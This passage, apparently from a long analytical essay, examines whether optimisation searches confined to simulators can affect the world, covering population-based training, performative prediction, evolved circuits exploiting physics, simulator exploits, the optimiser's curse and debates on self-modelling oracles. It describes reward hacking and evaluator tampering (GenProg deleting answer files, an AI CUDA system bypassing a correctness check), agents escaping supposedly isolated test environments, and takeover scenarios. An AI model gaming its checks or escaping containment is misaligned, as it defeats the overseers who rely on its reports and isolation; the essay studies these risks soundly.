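In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. The distorted prediction raises expected error by about 0.25 now and removes an error later. Ordinary training, which reduces only the present error, almost never produced the distortion.

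They then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains several learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still learned only to reduce its present error, but in large populations the learners often came to make the distorted prediction. Those that had made it earlier had easier data when the procedure compared learners, so it copied them.

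A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5 a round, and constant cooperation averages 0. The learners ignored future rewards by design, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they did. With population-based training, large populations often cooperated, and shorter intervals between comparisons made this more common.

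Krueger and colleagues largely prevented both effects by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. Some failures remained, and with ten learners and a comparison after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The remedy did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made the users' interests change faster and further. The additional change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so finding the incentive took a fairly capable learner. Because the researchers built the users to change in response to what they saw, the experiment shows that selection can increase such changes, but not how large they are on a real platform.

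One result counts against any argument that relies on a short-sighted objective. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates what each move is worth from past rewards, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It did so with no selection between learners and no weight on future rewards. A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so it credits the present move with a reward that the previous move earned.

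Short-sighted training can still work if its designers keep later outcomes out of the reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, a system learns each action only from its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this forecast without looking at what actually happened. In effect, the forecast is the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues use the same criterion as Everitt and colleagues to prove that an ordinary learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA learner has none.

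In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but so simple that almost any code would pass. MONA training led to a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. When the overseer's approval depended on real outcomes, the cheating across steps could return. A MONA learner still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it will not learn a good strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee.

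### Drift without steering

Rounds can have large effects on the world even when nothing selects across them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The paper studies what happens when people repeatedly deploy a model, collect new data and fit the next model to that data. Each fit takes its data as given, just as a design search takes its simulator as given.

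For example, suppose people publish every forecast for the invented companies in the oracle experiment and retrain on the results. The company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 after the first forecast. The next forecast is 7.8, and the profit becomes 8.88. The figures keep rising towards 10.5, where forecast and profit agree. That profit is 75% higher than the original 6, although nobody set out to raise it in any round.

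Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this final one stable, because retraining on the data it causes gives the same model back. They distinguish it from the optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data it would cause. Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads 75% of the time, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable. Retraining leads to the accurate forecast, and an optimiser would favour the exaggerated one only if it compared models by the data they would cause.

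Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. For instance, if any increase in the forecast raised the companies' profits by an even larger amount, the forecasts would grow without limit. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later work that extends the method to neural networks and slows retraining to prevent large jumps between rounds.

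A stable model can also perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest error on the data it causes. Separating the rounds removes the incentive to steer the world, but the deployed models can still change it.

### When a series of searches becomes a controller

A series of searches becomes a controller, like the heat-seeking missile, when the artefacts it produces change the world and measurements of that change shape the next artefact. The two ST5 antenna searches did not form a controller, because the first antenna had nothing to do with the change of orbit that prompted the second search. A company that designs a turbine, measures it in the river, corrects the simulator and designs the next turbine is running a controller, even if each search is isolated.

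That need not be alarming, since a thermostat is also a controller. If the measurements only make the simulator more accurate, the corrections move the series towards turbines that generate more real power, as the company wants. The series may also drift in other ways, but nothing selects for that drift.

The series of searches gains reach when a person or program selects for results in the world over several rounds. For example, the company might keep whichever search settings led to the best-selling turbines. Any turbine feature that increases sales can then spread, even one that no simulator represents, such as a blade that wears out just after the guarantee ends. Neither the company nor the search has to intend this. The same process occurs when programmers tune a chess engine on games against people.

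The size of this effect probably depends on how much selection takes place. A manager who compares three design programs once a year has few chances to select for it. An automated system that redesigns a product every night and promotes the settings with the best sales has many more, and it resembles the population-based training that changed the learners' behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

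The company could partly remedy this by borrowing from the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from answers that nobody reads. It would correct its simulator using only turbines with randomly chosen blades. The blade that the search picked would then have no influence on the next simulator, so shaking off the sensors would give it no advantage. However, the company would have to build some turbines that nobody wants, and managers could still select across rounds by looking at the sales figures.

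## Can the search affect the world while it is still running?

Taken literally, premise 1 is false of every search. A running computer draws current, warms the room and gives off weak radio waves, and the details vary with the candidate it is working on. These effects extend the optimiser's reach only if the search can use them. A blind search, which has no information except its candidates' scores, can use an effect only if it influences those scores and if small steps towards exploiting it each improve the score a little. An optimiser that already has a model of computers, networks and people does not need such steps, because it could plan in advance how to reach the outside world.

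### A circuit that told tones apart without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a blind search that scored its candidates on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by software. The search used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

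The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson supplied neither. Many people thought the task impossible, because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the waves it had to time.

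The search kept 50 circuits at a time. It copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by recombination and mutation. To score a circuit, a computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst:

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts) |

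The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero. Any other circuit that responded even slightly differently to the two tones scored above zero. His earlier attempts had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and logical 1, and they had failed.

The best of the first 50 random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

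Thompson then froze the outputs of individual cells and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells, including some with no connection through which they could have affected the output. Freezing one of the cells without such a connection badly degraded the circuit. He suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

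Later accounts have exaggerated how delicate the circuit was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and machines, describes it as working only at the temperature of the laboratory and exploiting the manufacturing quirks of one chip. Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that the chip had gone through during the search. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, it gave the wrong output for one of the tones a small fraction of the time. When he moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. A further 100 generations restored perfect performance.

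Chips differ enough for such a search to exploit. The manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip, and for years researchers could not run similar experiments on its successors because their formats were secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed the experiments on a modern chip whose format others had worked out. They loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. A simulator that treated the chips as identical would have predicted the same frequency for all four. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) then reported evolving a tone discriminator on modern hardware, so the original result was not peculiar to one chip of the 1990s.

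### Transistors that picked up radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor and a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell gave the search only ten transistors, on a board of electronic switches that could rewire them in under a millisecond. The tone experiment had suggested that a search could use parasitic capacitance in place of a capacitor. Parasitic capacitance is the small charge that wires and components store whether or not a designer wants them to.

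Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate. In preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise:

score = a, if f is 60 Hz or less

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, both over 20 samples taken within two milliseconds, and k is a scaling constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness, and the last bracket rewards closeness to 25 kHz.

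Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They produced a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, and these waves stayed steady enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the faint signal from draining away. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

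The researchers had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from the British mains, but not from the PCs. They set the 60 Hz limit so that a circuit could not earn credit for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz mains hum.

Even the circuits that did oscillate sometimes depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, though they worked again once the computer reloaded them. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed when it was disconnected.

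### Why a simulator shuts these solutions out

Both experiments tested each candidate as a real circuit and scored it by a measured voltage, so anything in the room that could change the voltage could change the score. In a digital simulation that left out radio signals, two circuits that differed only in how well they received them would have scored the same.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation inevitably leaves out most outside influences, because whoever writes it has to state how each one changes the simulated parts and has to keep the computation manageable. They simulated one of the real oscillators with all the parasitic capacitance they expected to find in the physical circuit, and it failed to oscillate. But when they simulated a circuit that had used the oscilloscope, and represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, the circuit worked, so the simulator could reproduce an outside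 influence once somebody had identified it and written it in.

Digital engineering mostly prevents a candidate from exploiting the transistors in the computer that runs the simulator. Thompson explains that human designers restrict how the parts of a circuit interact because they could not understand it otherwise. His experiment removed those restrictions, but an ordinary computer keeps them. Its transistors spend nearly all their time fully on or fully off, and a clock makes each step wait until the voltages have settled. A radio wave or warm weather changes the voltages slightly but leaves every 0 and 1 unchanged. A simulated antenna can therefore alter the currents in the processor without gaining an advantage.

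This is good evidence for premise 1 in the case of blind searches. The evolutionary algorithms in these experiments were much like the one that designed the ST5 antenna, and had no more information about their surroundings. They drew on the surrounding world because the score came from a measurement. Neither paper reports running the same search in both hardware and simulation, so the evidence does not come from a controlled comparison, but the explanation does not depend on the details of either task.

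The protection fails wherever a physical measurement affects the score. A common case is a search for faster software, where an evaluator may time each candidate program on a real machine. The timing depends on the machine's temperature, its memory and whatever else it is running, so people who tune software this way are optimising against the world, even if they call the test machine a simulator. A programming fault called a race condition has a similar effect, because it makes a result depend on which of two processes finishes first.

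### How far accident can take a blind search

Even when a path out exists, a blind search has to find it. Suppose that using the path requires n particular bits of the candidate to be right, and that getting some of them right earns nothing. A random candidate then succeeds with probability

1 / 2ⁿ

Thompson's run scored about 250,000 circuits, each with 1,800 bits. That many random tries is enough, on average, to hit a pattern of about 18 bits once. Doubling the number of tries adds only one bit, so the ST5 antenna search, with about 20,000 candidates, was enough for a pattern of about 14 bits.

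The hardware searches did much better than this because their scores gave credit for partial success, which the researchers had to work to arrange. Thompson replaced an all-or-nothing score with a graded one, and Layzell rewarded noise. Whitley and colleagues found that most random circuits scored exactly zero, so they sampled a few dozen until one scored above zero and started the search from that one. Nobody arranges for a score to reward partial progress towards leaving a simulator, so a candidate that is halfway to opening a network connection scores no better than one that is nowhere near it.

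How likely a candidate is to affect the world during the search depends on what candidates are made of. In the ST5 search, the four commands could only place or turn a wire, so no combination of them could open a network connection, however long the search ran. If the candidates are programs in a general-purpose language, and the evaluator runs them with ordinary permissions, a short command may be enough. A random string of three letters matches any given three-letter command about once in 17,600 tries. Such an accident might delete files or fill a disk, but it would extend the search's reach only if the result also raised the score. Most cases where it does fall under the problem of candidates that exploit scoring code.

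A reader of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), an essay by Steven Byrnes about a safer kind of question-answering system, imagined a program whose accidental effects go much further. Its only goal is to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw that lets it write to memory outside its own share. Later it happens to find the network, discovers that certain messages bring back replies full of zeros, and floods the internet with traffic. By the end it is producing enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The reader admits that the story involves a lot of luck, but points out that evolution is also a simple process and has produced very complicated results.

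The score in the story is generous because it counts zeros wherever they come from, so each new machine the program controls raises it. A turbine's simulated power does not rise when the search gains control of a second computer. Even in the story, the program gets no reward for approaching the security flaw before finding it. Evolution had billions of years, and at almost every stage, living things that got slightly better at surviving left more descendants. A design search would need something similar for its accidents to accumulate.

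### A proposer that knows more than the simulator

Many newer design searches make informed changes to candidates rather than random ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose the candidates. People supply a starting program and an evaluator. The models write changes to the program, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions are added to the models' input for later changes. In one application, AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the evaluator tested each candidate rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads.

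A simulator of this kind represents only jobs and machines. But the language models were trained on a large part of what people have written, including a great deal about networks, computer security and AI. The search as a whole therefore contains far more information about the world than its simulator does.

This weakens the argument for premise 2 that a search cannot favour a candidate for a difference that exists only in the world. The evaluator still cannot do so, but it now picks the winner from P, the candidates the model proposes, rather than from the full set A. A model that designs river turbines may have been trained on text about fish. It could propose only blades that spare fish, or only blades that kill them, and the evaluator would pick the most powerful blade from either set. The score rewards neither choice, so a systematic bias would have to come from the model's earlier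 training or its instructions.

Premise 1 raises the separate question of whether a proposer with so much knowledge could act on the world before the search ends. That depends partly on what the proposer is connected to. If the model can only output a list of coordinates, and the evaluator treats them only as a shape, the model has no better way to affect the world during the run than the ST5 program had. It could still embed something in the shape for people to build later, but that would be an effect of the artefact. If the evaluator executes what the model writes, or if the model can run commands and browse the web while it works on a proposal, it does have a way. The model may already have information about that route, so it wouldn't have to find it by chance.

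### How much does a designer need to model?

Perhaps a good designer could do without that knowledge. The AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed a related question in September 2021 and later published the transcript. Ngo suggested that systems built to solve intellectual problems would be safer than systems built to achieve outcomes in the world. They agreed that a machine for proving mathematical theorems might become superhuman without very quickly becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that a search procedure could give such a machine the direction it needed without requiring it to reflect on itself.

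They disagreed about science. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for thinking it more dangerous than mathematics. People have to judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And designing experiments is already planning, because it involves searching for arrangements of the world that would have particular consequences.

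Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are hardly different from mathematics to people moving about in bodies. He thought a system between these extremes could solve scientific problems with very little awareness that it is an AI or that people are training it. Data from a particle collider is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body. He also thought self-modelling was hard to acquire by accident, because organisms developed it only under strong selection.

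Yudkowsky separated the question of whether a system must model itself to do science from the question of whether people who build a system that does science will have built something very close to one that models itself, so that it could acquire self-modelling by accident if that were even slightly useful. He compared this to a system trained to drive only red cars, which has nearly everything it needs to drive a blue one.

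He allowed for intermediate cases. An AI that studied only observations it had played no part in causing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". Another case was a system that reasons about causes and effects in a single domain. Programmers would supply the domain in advance, rather than have the system learn it in a general way, and this reasoning would stay separate from the rest of the system.

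The ST5 search fits that last description closely. Its only causal reasoning was the calculation of how wires radiate, which a separate, ready-made program performed. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also fits, but the language models used alongside it do not, because they learned about cause and effect in general from text on many subjects. Scoring their work with a narrow simulator does not make their reasoning narrow.

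Yudkowsky also objected that these restricted systems would not be useful enough. He was looking for a "pivotal act", a use of AI drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he could not think of one that needed only such limited abilities. This objection is serious if the aim is to save the world with a design search, but it does not apply to using one for a task such as designing an antenna.

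Ngo also expected that training could leave out dangerous abilities. A system trained on tasks lasting a few hours might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because training had never rewarded it for remembering. Yudkowsky answered that models can exceed such limits, and recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or fragments of text, that could then handle about 4,000. The argument about what a model might acquire by accident now matters somewhat less in practice, because AI companies deliberately train general models to carry out long tasks with software tools and to describe themselves correctly as AI systems. An engineer who uses one of those models to propose designs has to assume that it has these abilities.

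### An oracle with no concept of itself

In his essay, Byrnes tries to keep the general knowledge and remove only the self-knowledge. He imagines a system that builds a detailed model of the world by learning to predict missing pieces of internet data, but has nothing in that model marked as "me". If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project is using that supercomputer, but it would not conclude that it is that project.

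People would have a simple program search this system's world model, rather than ask the system for advice. The program might look for the least improbable story in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the story involved a scientist combining two therapies, people would try the combination themselves.

Byrnes argued that a system needs information about both what it is doing, such as writing a 0 in a certain register, and what follows from that, such as a programmer reading the 0 and changing her behaviour, to influence the world on purpose. The second kind is very hard to hide, because the world is full of evidence about the effects of computers. One reader who had worked with customer data agreed, saying that his company had removed personal details to meet a legal standard and later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. Byrnes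 proposed hiding the first kind instead, by labelling some of the program's variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the program, and verifying that the two never mix.

In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes distinguished two levels of optimisation. At level 1, a helpful action happens no more often than chance at first, but the system repeats it once it has succeeded, as when a mutation spreads through bacteria. At level 2, the system takes the action from the start because it has predicted the result. The evolved radio is an example of level 1 optimisation in the real world. A chess engine operates at level 2, but it considers only causal paths inside the game. Byrnes considered level 1 manageable and thought the great danger was level 2 optimisation in the real world, which he believed requires both a world model and self-knowledge.

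One reader accepted that the oracle would probably be safe if it existed, but doubted that anyone could build it. The reader argued that a system that affects the world will often predict the world better if it represents its own influence. Training for accurate prediction would then favour the self-knowledge that Byrnes wanted to exclude, and nobody could tell beforehand whether it had appeared. Byrnes conceded that one of his examples, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, might have self-knowledge.

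Others questioned whether self-knowledge was the right thing to remove. Evolution has no concept of itself, yet it produces creatures that protect themselves and gather resources. Similarly, if people run many prediction systems and shut down those they find less useful, the survivors may share whatever features kept them running, including biased predictions. Krueger and colleagues saw this kind of selection across rounds in their experiments.

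Another reader thought that whether the system is an agent depends on how it chooses its output. On this view, a system that picks its words by predicting their effects is an agent even if it has no record of which computer it runs on, while one that only reports what its model contains does not become an agent when the sentence "I am running on this computer" is added to its memory. People should therefore examine the rule that selects the output, which is easier to inspect than a learned model's representation of itself. The same reader doubted that the safety would last, because anyone with a powerful model of the whole world could soon build an agent around it.

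A blind design search such as the ST5 program automatically meets Byrnes's condition, because it has no concepts, and therefore none of itself. Byrnes proposed a way to keep a system trained on a vast amount of text from forming a concept of itself, though he called the proposal preliminary brainstorming. Commercial language models do not meet the condition, since they can describe themselves and their makers.

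### A trap in the plan and an escape from the box

Suppose a company asks a general model to work for a week on a new battery. This could go wrong in two ways. The model might deliver a trap disguised as a battery design, which does harm when somebody builds it. Or it might do harm during the week, by escaping from its computer.

The distinction between an escape during the search and a trap in the final design matters because precautions against one may do nothing about the other. Even perfect isolation doesn't stop the computer from outputting a trap, and inspecting the final design is too late if the model escaped while the search was still running. Only the escape concerns premise 1. How dangerous a trap could be depends on whether a plan is any safer than an action, which is a separate dispute.

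For an easy design problem, it seems far-fetched that the search would affect the world while running. A blind search tries shapes and compares numbers, and nothing in that process resembles a decision to act outside the simulator. A hard problem that needs new ideas may require a search in which the model chooses what to read, sets itself smaller goals such as understanding why an electrolyte breaks down, and gives up on approaches that fail. These are plans and actions even though they happen inside the computer. Another smaller goal that would help is getting more computing power, which people outside the computer control.

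Nobody has a method that guarantees a capable general model will pursue every useful goal inside the computer and none outside it, so developers rely on blocking its paths to the outside world. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure from Anthropic both reported that AI agents had reached real systems from test environments meant to be isolated.

These reports refute any general claim that software in a test environment stays there. They also show that the people who run an environment can be wrong about whether it is isolated, so describing a search as "running in a simulator" is weak evidence for premise 1 until somebody has checked the connections. But the agents were general models in computer security tests, where they could issue commands and their task was to act on computer systems. A program that bends simulated wires cannot issue commands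 and has no representation of a network, so the incidents hardly change the case for trusting it.

A search like AlphaEvolve falls between the two. Its models have the same kind of knowledge as those agents. But the engineers decide whether the models can do anything except submit candidates, and whether a candidate has network access when the evaluator runs it. If the engineers let the model look up papers, install software or debug its own code on a connected machine, the design task stays just as narrow, but the simulator no longer determines what the model can affect during the run.

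## What happens when the search exploits errors in the simulator?

A search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, so any mistake that raises a candidate's score makes that candidate more likely to be kept. The mistake may be a wrong prediction, as with the bicycle frame's weak welds, or a false score, as with the penalty that wrapped round to a high score. Wrong predictions break premise 4 of the safety argument and false scores break premise 2. They need different repairs, because a better model of steel would not fix a program that stores the wrong number.

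### The optimiser's curse

Even a simulator that is right on average will overrate the winner. Suppose that N candidates all have the same true quality q, and that candidate i receives the score

xᵢ = q + eᵢ

The errors eᵢ are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The candidate with the largest error wins, so its score is too high by the largest of the N errors. If Φ(z) is the probability that a single error is smaller than z × s, then the probability that all N errors are smaller is

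Φ(z)ᴺ

For a thousand candidates, this probability passes one half at z = 3.2, and the largest error also averages about 3.2s. For a million candidates, the average is about 4.9s. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for people who rank options by estimated value. In its simplest example, three options are all worth nothing, and the one that looks best has an expected score of 0.85s.

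The overestimate grows slowly, since a thousand times as many candidates adds only about 1.7s. The ST5 antenna search tried about 20,000 candidates, which would give an overestimate of about 4s if the candidates had been equally good and their errors independent. Neither condition held. The search bred its candidates from one another, and similar wires have similar errors, so there were fewer independent chances of a large overestimate. But breeding also lets each generation move further into a region where the simulator is wrong. If a simulator overrates thick wires, thick-wired candidates are more likely to be selected as parents, and some of their offspring will have even thicker wires.

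Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose their true quality follows a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation t. The expected quality of a candidate with score x is then

m + (t² / (t² + s²)) × (x − m)

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls every score back towards the average. If quality and error vary equally (t = s), only half of a candidate's lead over the average is real. The best of a thousand candidates will score about 4.6s above average but be only about 2.3s better than average, so it is a good candidate whose score is about 2.3s too high. If quality varies three times as much as error, the overestimate falls to about 1s. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their own paper, and the corrected figures also show a smaller overestimate when the true values are further apart.

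Shrinkage doesn't change which candidate is chosen when every score is equally uncertain, only the expected qualities. When the uncertainties differ, it can also change the choice. Suppose the average quality is 0 and t is 3. Candidate A scores 10 with an error of standard deviation 9, and candidate B scores 6 with an error of standard deviation 1. The formula gives A an expected quality of 1 and B an expected quality of 5.4, so a search that picks the highest score chooses A, which has the lower expected quality.

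All of this assumes normal errors, which are almost never enormous. Many simulators instead have heavy-tailed errors, meaning that they are accurate for nearly every candidate but wildly wrong about a few. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault, that the fault adds a random bonus far larger than any real difference in quality, and that good and bad candidates trigger it equally often. A search through 100 candidates will probably trigger no faults, and its winner will be about 2.5t better than average. A search through a million will trigger about 100, and the candidate with the largest bonus will win. That candidate's expected quality is only average, so the larger search uses 10,000 times as much computing and produces a worse design on average. With normal errors, more search keeps improving the winner's expected quality, though slowly.

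### Free energy from bad arithmetic

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes several heavy-tailed simulator faults. Its 32 anecdotes were selected from 90 submissions, so they are good evidence that searches find such faults, but not of how often.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and tried to get them to swim. His physics program at first used the Euler method, which calculates the forces at one instant and treats them as constant until the next time step. The error is easy to work out for a weight on a spring. In each step, the weight's energy is multiplied by

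1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight swings. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains about 1% over 100 steps. If it swings ten times faster, its energy grows 2.7-fold in the same number of steps, all of it from nowhere. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the search found a similar weakness. It favoured creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

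Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the program pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Because the simulator's accuracy depended on the robot being tested, the search could select robots that were simulated inaccurately.

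In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take a long time, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number was too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator registered no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Fixing one error in a simulator does not guarantee that the search's next result will be valid. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

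The collection also includes cases where the simulator was accurate but the score was badly chosen. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, he got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Tall, rigid bodies fall over in the real world too, so a more accurate simulator would have produced the same result.

### A game with no fireballs

People wrote those simulators by hand. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) instead trained neural networks to imitate a video game, then searched for a good player inside the imitation. In the game, monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player dodges them by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

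Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible in the predicted game. A temperature setting determined how much randomness went into each prediction. The researchers ran the search at five temperatures and tested the resulting controllers 100 times in the real game.

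| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller had no fireballs to avoid and learned nothing useful. In some early runs the monsters began to fire, but the controller moved in ways that made the fireballs vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predicting network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

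Raising the temperature made the simulated game less predictable, and tricks that depended on exact errors stopped working. At 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the simulated one. The result is encouraging but noisy, because individual games at that setting varied by about 556 steps around the average. The simulated scores also don't show that 1.15 is a good choice, since they are highest at the setting that transfers worst. Finding the right temperature therefore requires a small search in the world, by trying the controllers in the real game.

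### Learned simulators since then

Newer learned simulators generate realistic video of how a robot's surroundings respond to its actions, but searches still exploit their mistakes. *PlayWorld* (2026) fine-tuned robot control programs inside such models. In several runs with the comparison models, the programs partly collapsed into actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality but earned a high reward in the simulation. Even a slight mistake about depth or contact can decide whether a simulated gripper holds an object, and training then favours the movements that benefit from the mistake. Improvements from a model trained on more varied robot play did carry over to real robots, so the problem depends heavily on the simulator's quality.

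Small errors also build up over time. *WoVR* (2026) describes long simulated attempts that drift from physics and end in success where a real attempt would have failed. To limit this, it starts many attempts from recorded moments close to the decisive contact, so the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong.

A fixed simulator can become less accurate for a controller as the controller improves. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that such a simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed controller reaches. One system therefore trains the simulator further on the improved controller's attempts. This improves accuracy, but it also replaces a single search with a series of linked searches.

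The same difficulty affects "offline" design optimisation, in which engineers have a fixed set of past designs with measured results and can make no new measurements during the search. They fit a model to these records and search for the design it rates highest. The central problem, according to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), is that the best designs may be unlike any in the records, and the search moves towards regions where the model has little data. A model can pass an ordinary accuracy test on randomly chosen past designs and still mislead the search, because testing it on typical designs doesn't show how accurately it rates the extreme ones the search reaches.

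### Scores that the evaluator gets wrong

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a case involving GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution. GenProg compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one candidate deleted the files. With no answers left to compare, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals. This was the kind of tampering that the causal diagram of a stored score allowed for, and it involved no wrong prediction about the world.

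Language models have made such faults easier to find. In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels. These are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips and do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with a trusted program's and timed both. The search was partly in the world, because the timing was done on a real chip, but the correctness check was ordinary software.

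Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders could not reproduce them, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Its chief executive, David Ha, then put the likely gain at 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of an interview in Nikkei Asia.

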